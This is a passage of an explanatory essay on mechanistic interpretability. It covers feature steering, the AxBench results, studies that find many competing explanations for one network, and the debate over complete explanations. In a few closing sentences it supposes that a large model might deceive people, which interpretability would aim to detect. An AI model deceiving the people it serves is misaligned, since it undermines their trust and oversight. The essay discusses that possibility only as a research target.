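Researchers can also test an explanation of a large model by changing one learned feature and checking whether the output changes as the feature's label suggests. This is called steering. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. In the Dallas example, they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

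The second result is much better evidence, because many changes could make a model talk about bridges, but few would make it name the capital of a state that the question never mentions. We would expect this result if the model first looks up the state and then its capital.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match the calculations of an ordinary model that was already trained, along with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers.

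Steering often works less well than these examples suggest. The AxBench benchmark, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, scores ways to make a model bring a given concept into its answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. On two of Google's Gemma models, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and further training came next. Features from sparse autoencoders did badly and scored below even a very simple method, which subtracts a model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it, and adds the difference to the model's activity as it answers.

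Part of the problem was the choice of features. Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov pointed out that features that respond to a concept often don't make a model write about it. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold. The automatic label for the "John" neuron had the same fault.

People can control a model by prompting it without knowing what happens inside, just as they can build a television from a kit without being able to explain how it works. So AxBench doesn't show that prompting explains a model better than features do, but it does undermine the argument that features must be correct because they are useful for control. It also casts some doubt on the features' labels. If a feature really is how a model represents a concept, turning it up should usually produce that concept, unless the change is so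 large that it disrupts everything else.

### Many explanations of one network

Two different explanations of the same network might both pass every test so far. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. They tried every subset of the network and found 85 that could do the task alone. They then looked for ways to describe the neurons in each subset as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 such descriptions, an average of about 536 per subset. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 places where the network seemed to carry out one or the other.

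The small network from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its first neuron counts the inputs that are on, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. To describe the neuron as on or off, we have to choose a cut-off. It is an "or" gate if we treat any activity above 0 as on, and an "and" gate if we treat only activity above 1 as on. The second neuron is already an "and" gate, so the first has to be an "or" gate for the two together to determine the output.

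If we split the first neuron into two identical ones, each with half the effect, three descriptions are acceptable instead of one, because as long as we describe one of the two as "or", we can describe the other either way. Larger networks have more of this redundancy. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000.

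Some of this variety comes from requiring explanations to use logic gates. If an explanation can instead say that the neuron counts its inputs, nobody has to choose a cut-off. The 85 subsets are harder to dismiss, but they passed an easy test, since the complete network may not rely on a subset that could do the task alone. Freezing one subset while leaving the rest alone, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuits, would expose some of the subsets the network doesn't rely on.

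Harder training also seems to help. Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer acceptable descriptions, though the improvement levelled off after four functions. Méloux and colleagues warn against assuming that the problem disappears in large models. They found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a popular test can become meaningless. A researcher swaps part of a model's activity between two questions, such as the one about Dallas and one about a Californian city, and measures how often the answer changes as the explanation predicts. The researcher needs a mapping to identify which aspect of the activity represents the US state, and the result depends on how complicated that mapping is allowed to be.

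Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm for the task. The main assumptions are that each input produces a distinct pattern in the network and that, for each possible answer, some pattern produces it. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then detect the pattern for Dallas, compute the state itself, and swap in a pattern that produces the desired answer, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

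This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With a flexible enough mapping, the untrained models got a perfect score for carrying out an algorithm that finds the right name.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which can rotate and stretch the activity but can't do much computing. That works if models store information linearly, but there is evidence that they don't always. Researchers who allow only simple mappings may therefore miss part of the mechanism, but allowing complicated ones may lead them to find mechanisms that aren't there. As training went on, a simpler mapping was enough for a perfect score. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its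 complexity, though it would be natural to prefer explanations that need only a simple mapping.

### Proposed remedies

One response is to stop expecting a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that look very different but make the same predictions. If only prediction and control matter, a researcher can use whichever explanation is convenient. This fits the view of Williams and colleagues that the best way to divide up a network depends on the purpose. The two problems differ slightly, though, because a cell and its molecules are both real and descriptions of them don't compete, whereas Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose at the same level. If a neuron is only an "or" gate, a researcher who calls it an "and" gate is wrong.

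Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests for people who do want a single explanation. These could require a researcher to account for all of a network's activity and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the longer experience of neuroscientists. They want researchers to treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis, show that the network uses a piece of information rather than merely containing it, and work out how the parts depend on one another. They also want to know which results depend on how the network is measured.

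An experiment can show that a part of a network matters without showing what it does. If an experimenter suddenly silences a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird stops singing properly. But if the experimenter permanently destroys the region, the bird recovers, because other regions do the singing and the sudden change had only disrupted them. Removing a part of a language model can also mislead, since later parts can make up for a missing attention head. Removing a part and watching the output is therefore not enough. A researcher should say what the part is supposed to do, then predict which later signals will change and which will not.

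Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same across networks. For example, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents the clock and pizza methods of modular addition as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. A researcher who could not decide between the two methods could still be confident of what they share.

One could treat Méloux and colleagues' results in the same way, and believe only what all the surviving explanations have in common. That would be safe, but they might not have much in common. Hu and colleagues' principles may also leave more than one explanation, but they make it harder to mistake the first explanation that works for the only one.

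### How much researchers should try to explain

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025) that the search for complete mechanisms is a mistake. They say that years of effort have produced little of practical value, and that because large models are complex systems, nobody should expect to compress one into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather start with broad patterns of activity that represent concepts like honesty, and study how those patterns affect behaviour.

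Their pessimism about complete explanations is reasonable given the evidence so far. The most thorough tests have succeeded on networks that add, compare four numbers or close brackets. Gao and colleagues themselves acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Williams and colleagues reject one of Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticisms, that the field is reductionist, because an explanation in terms of large parts is just as mechanistic. If a broad pattern for honesty affects a model's output, the pattern is a component that researchers can test by intervention like any other. On this point, the two sides disagree mainly about where to start.

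Others reply that an explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the addition network, announced in late 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would stop trying to fully reverse-engineer models and work on more immediate problems. Anthropic's team later did much the same. Gao and colleagues still want complete explanations of small models, but as a compromise for the leading models, they suggest training a sparse model to match a large one only on a narrow set of important texts, such as those where the large model might deceive somebody.

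How much of a model must be explained depends on what the explanation is for. To find out why a model gave one bad answer, a researcher may need to explain only the few parts that led to it, and can confirm the finding by changing them. Guaranteeing that the model will never deceive anyone requires explaining far more of it. Yip and colleagues point out that every unexplained part leaves room for unanticipated behaviour, and in a large model most parts are still unexplained.
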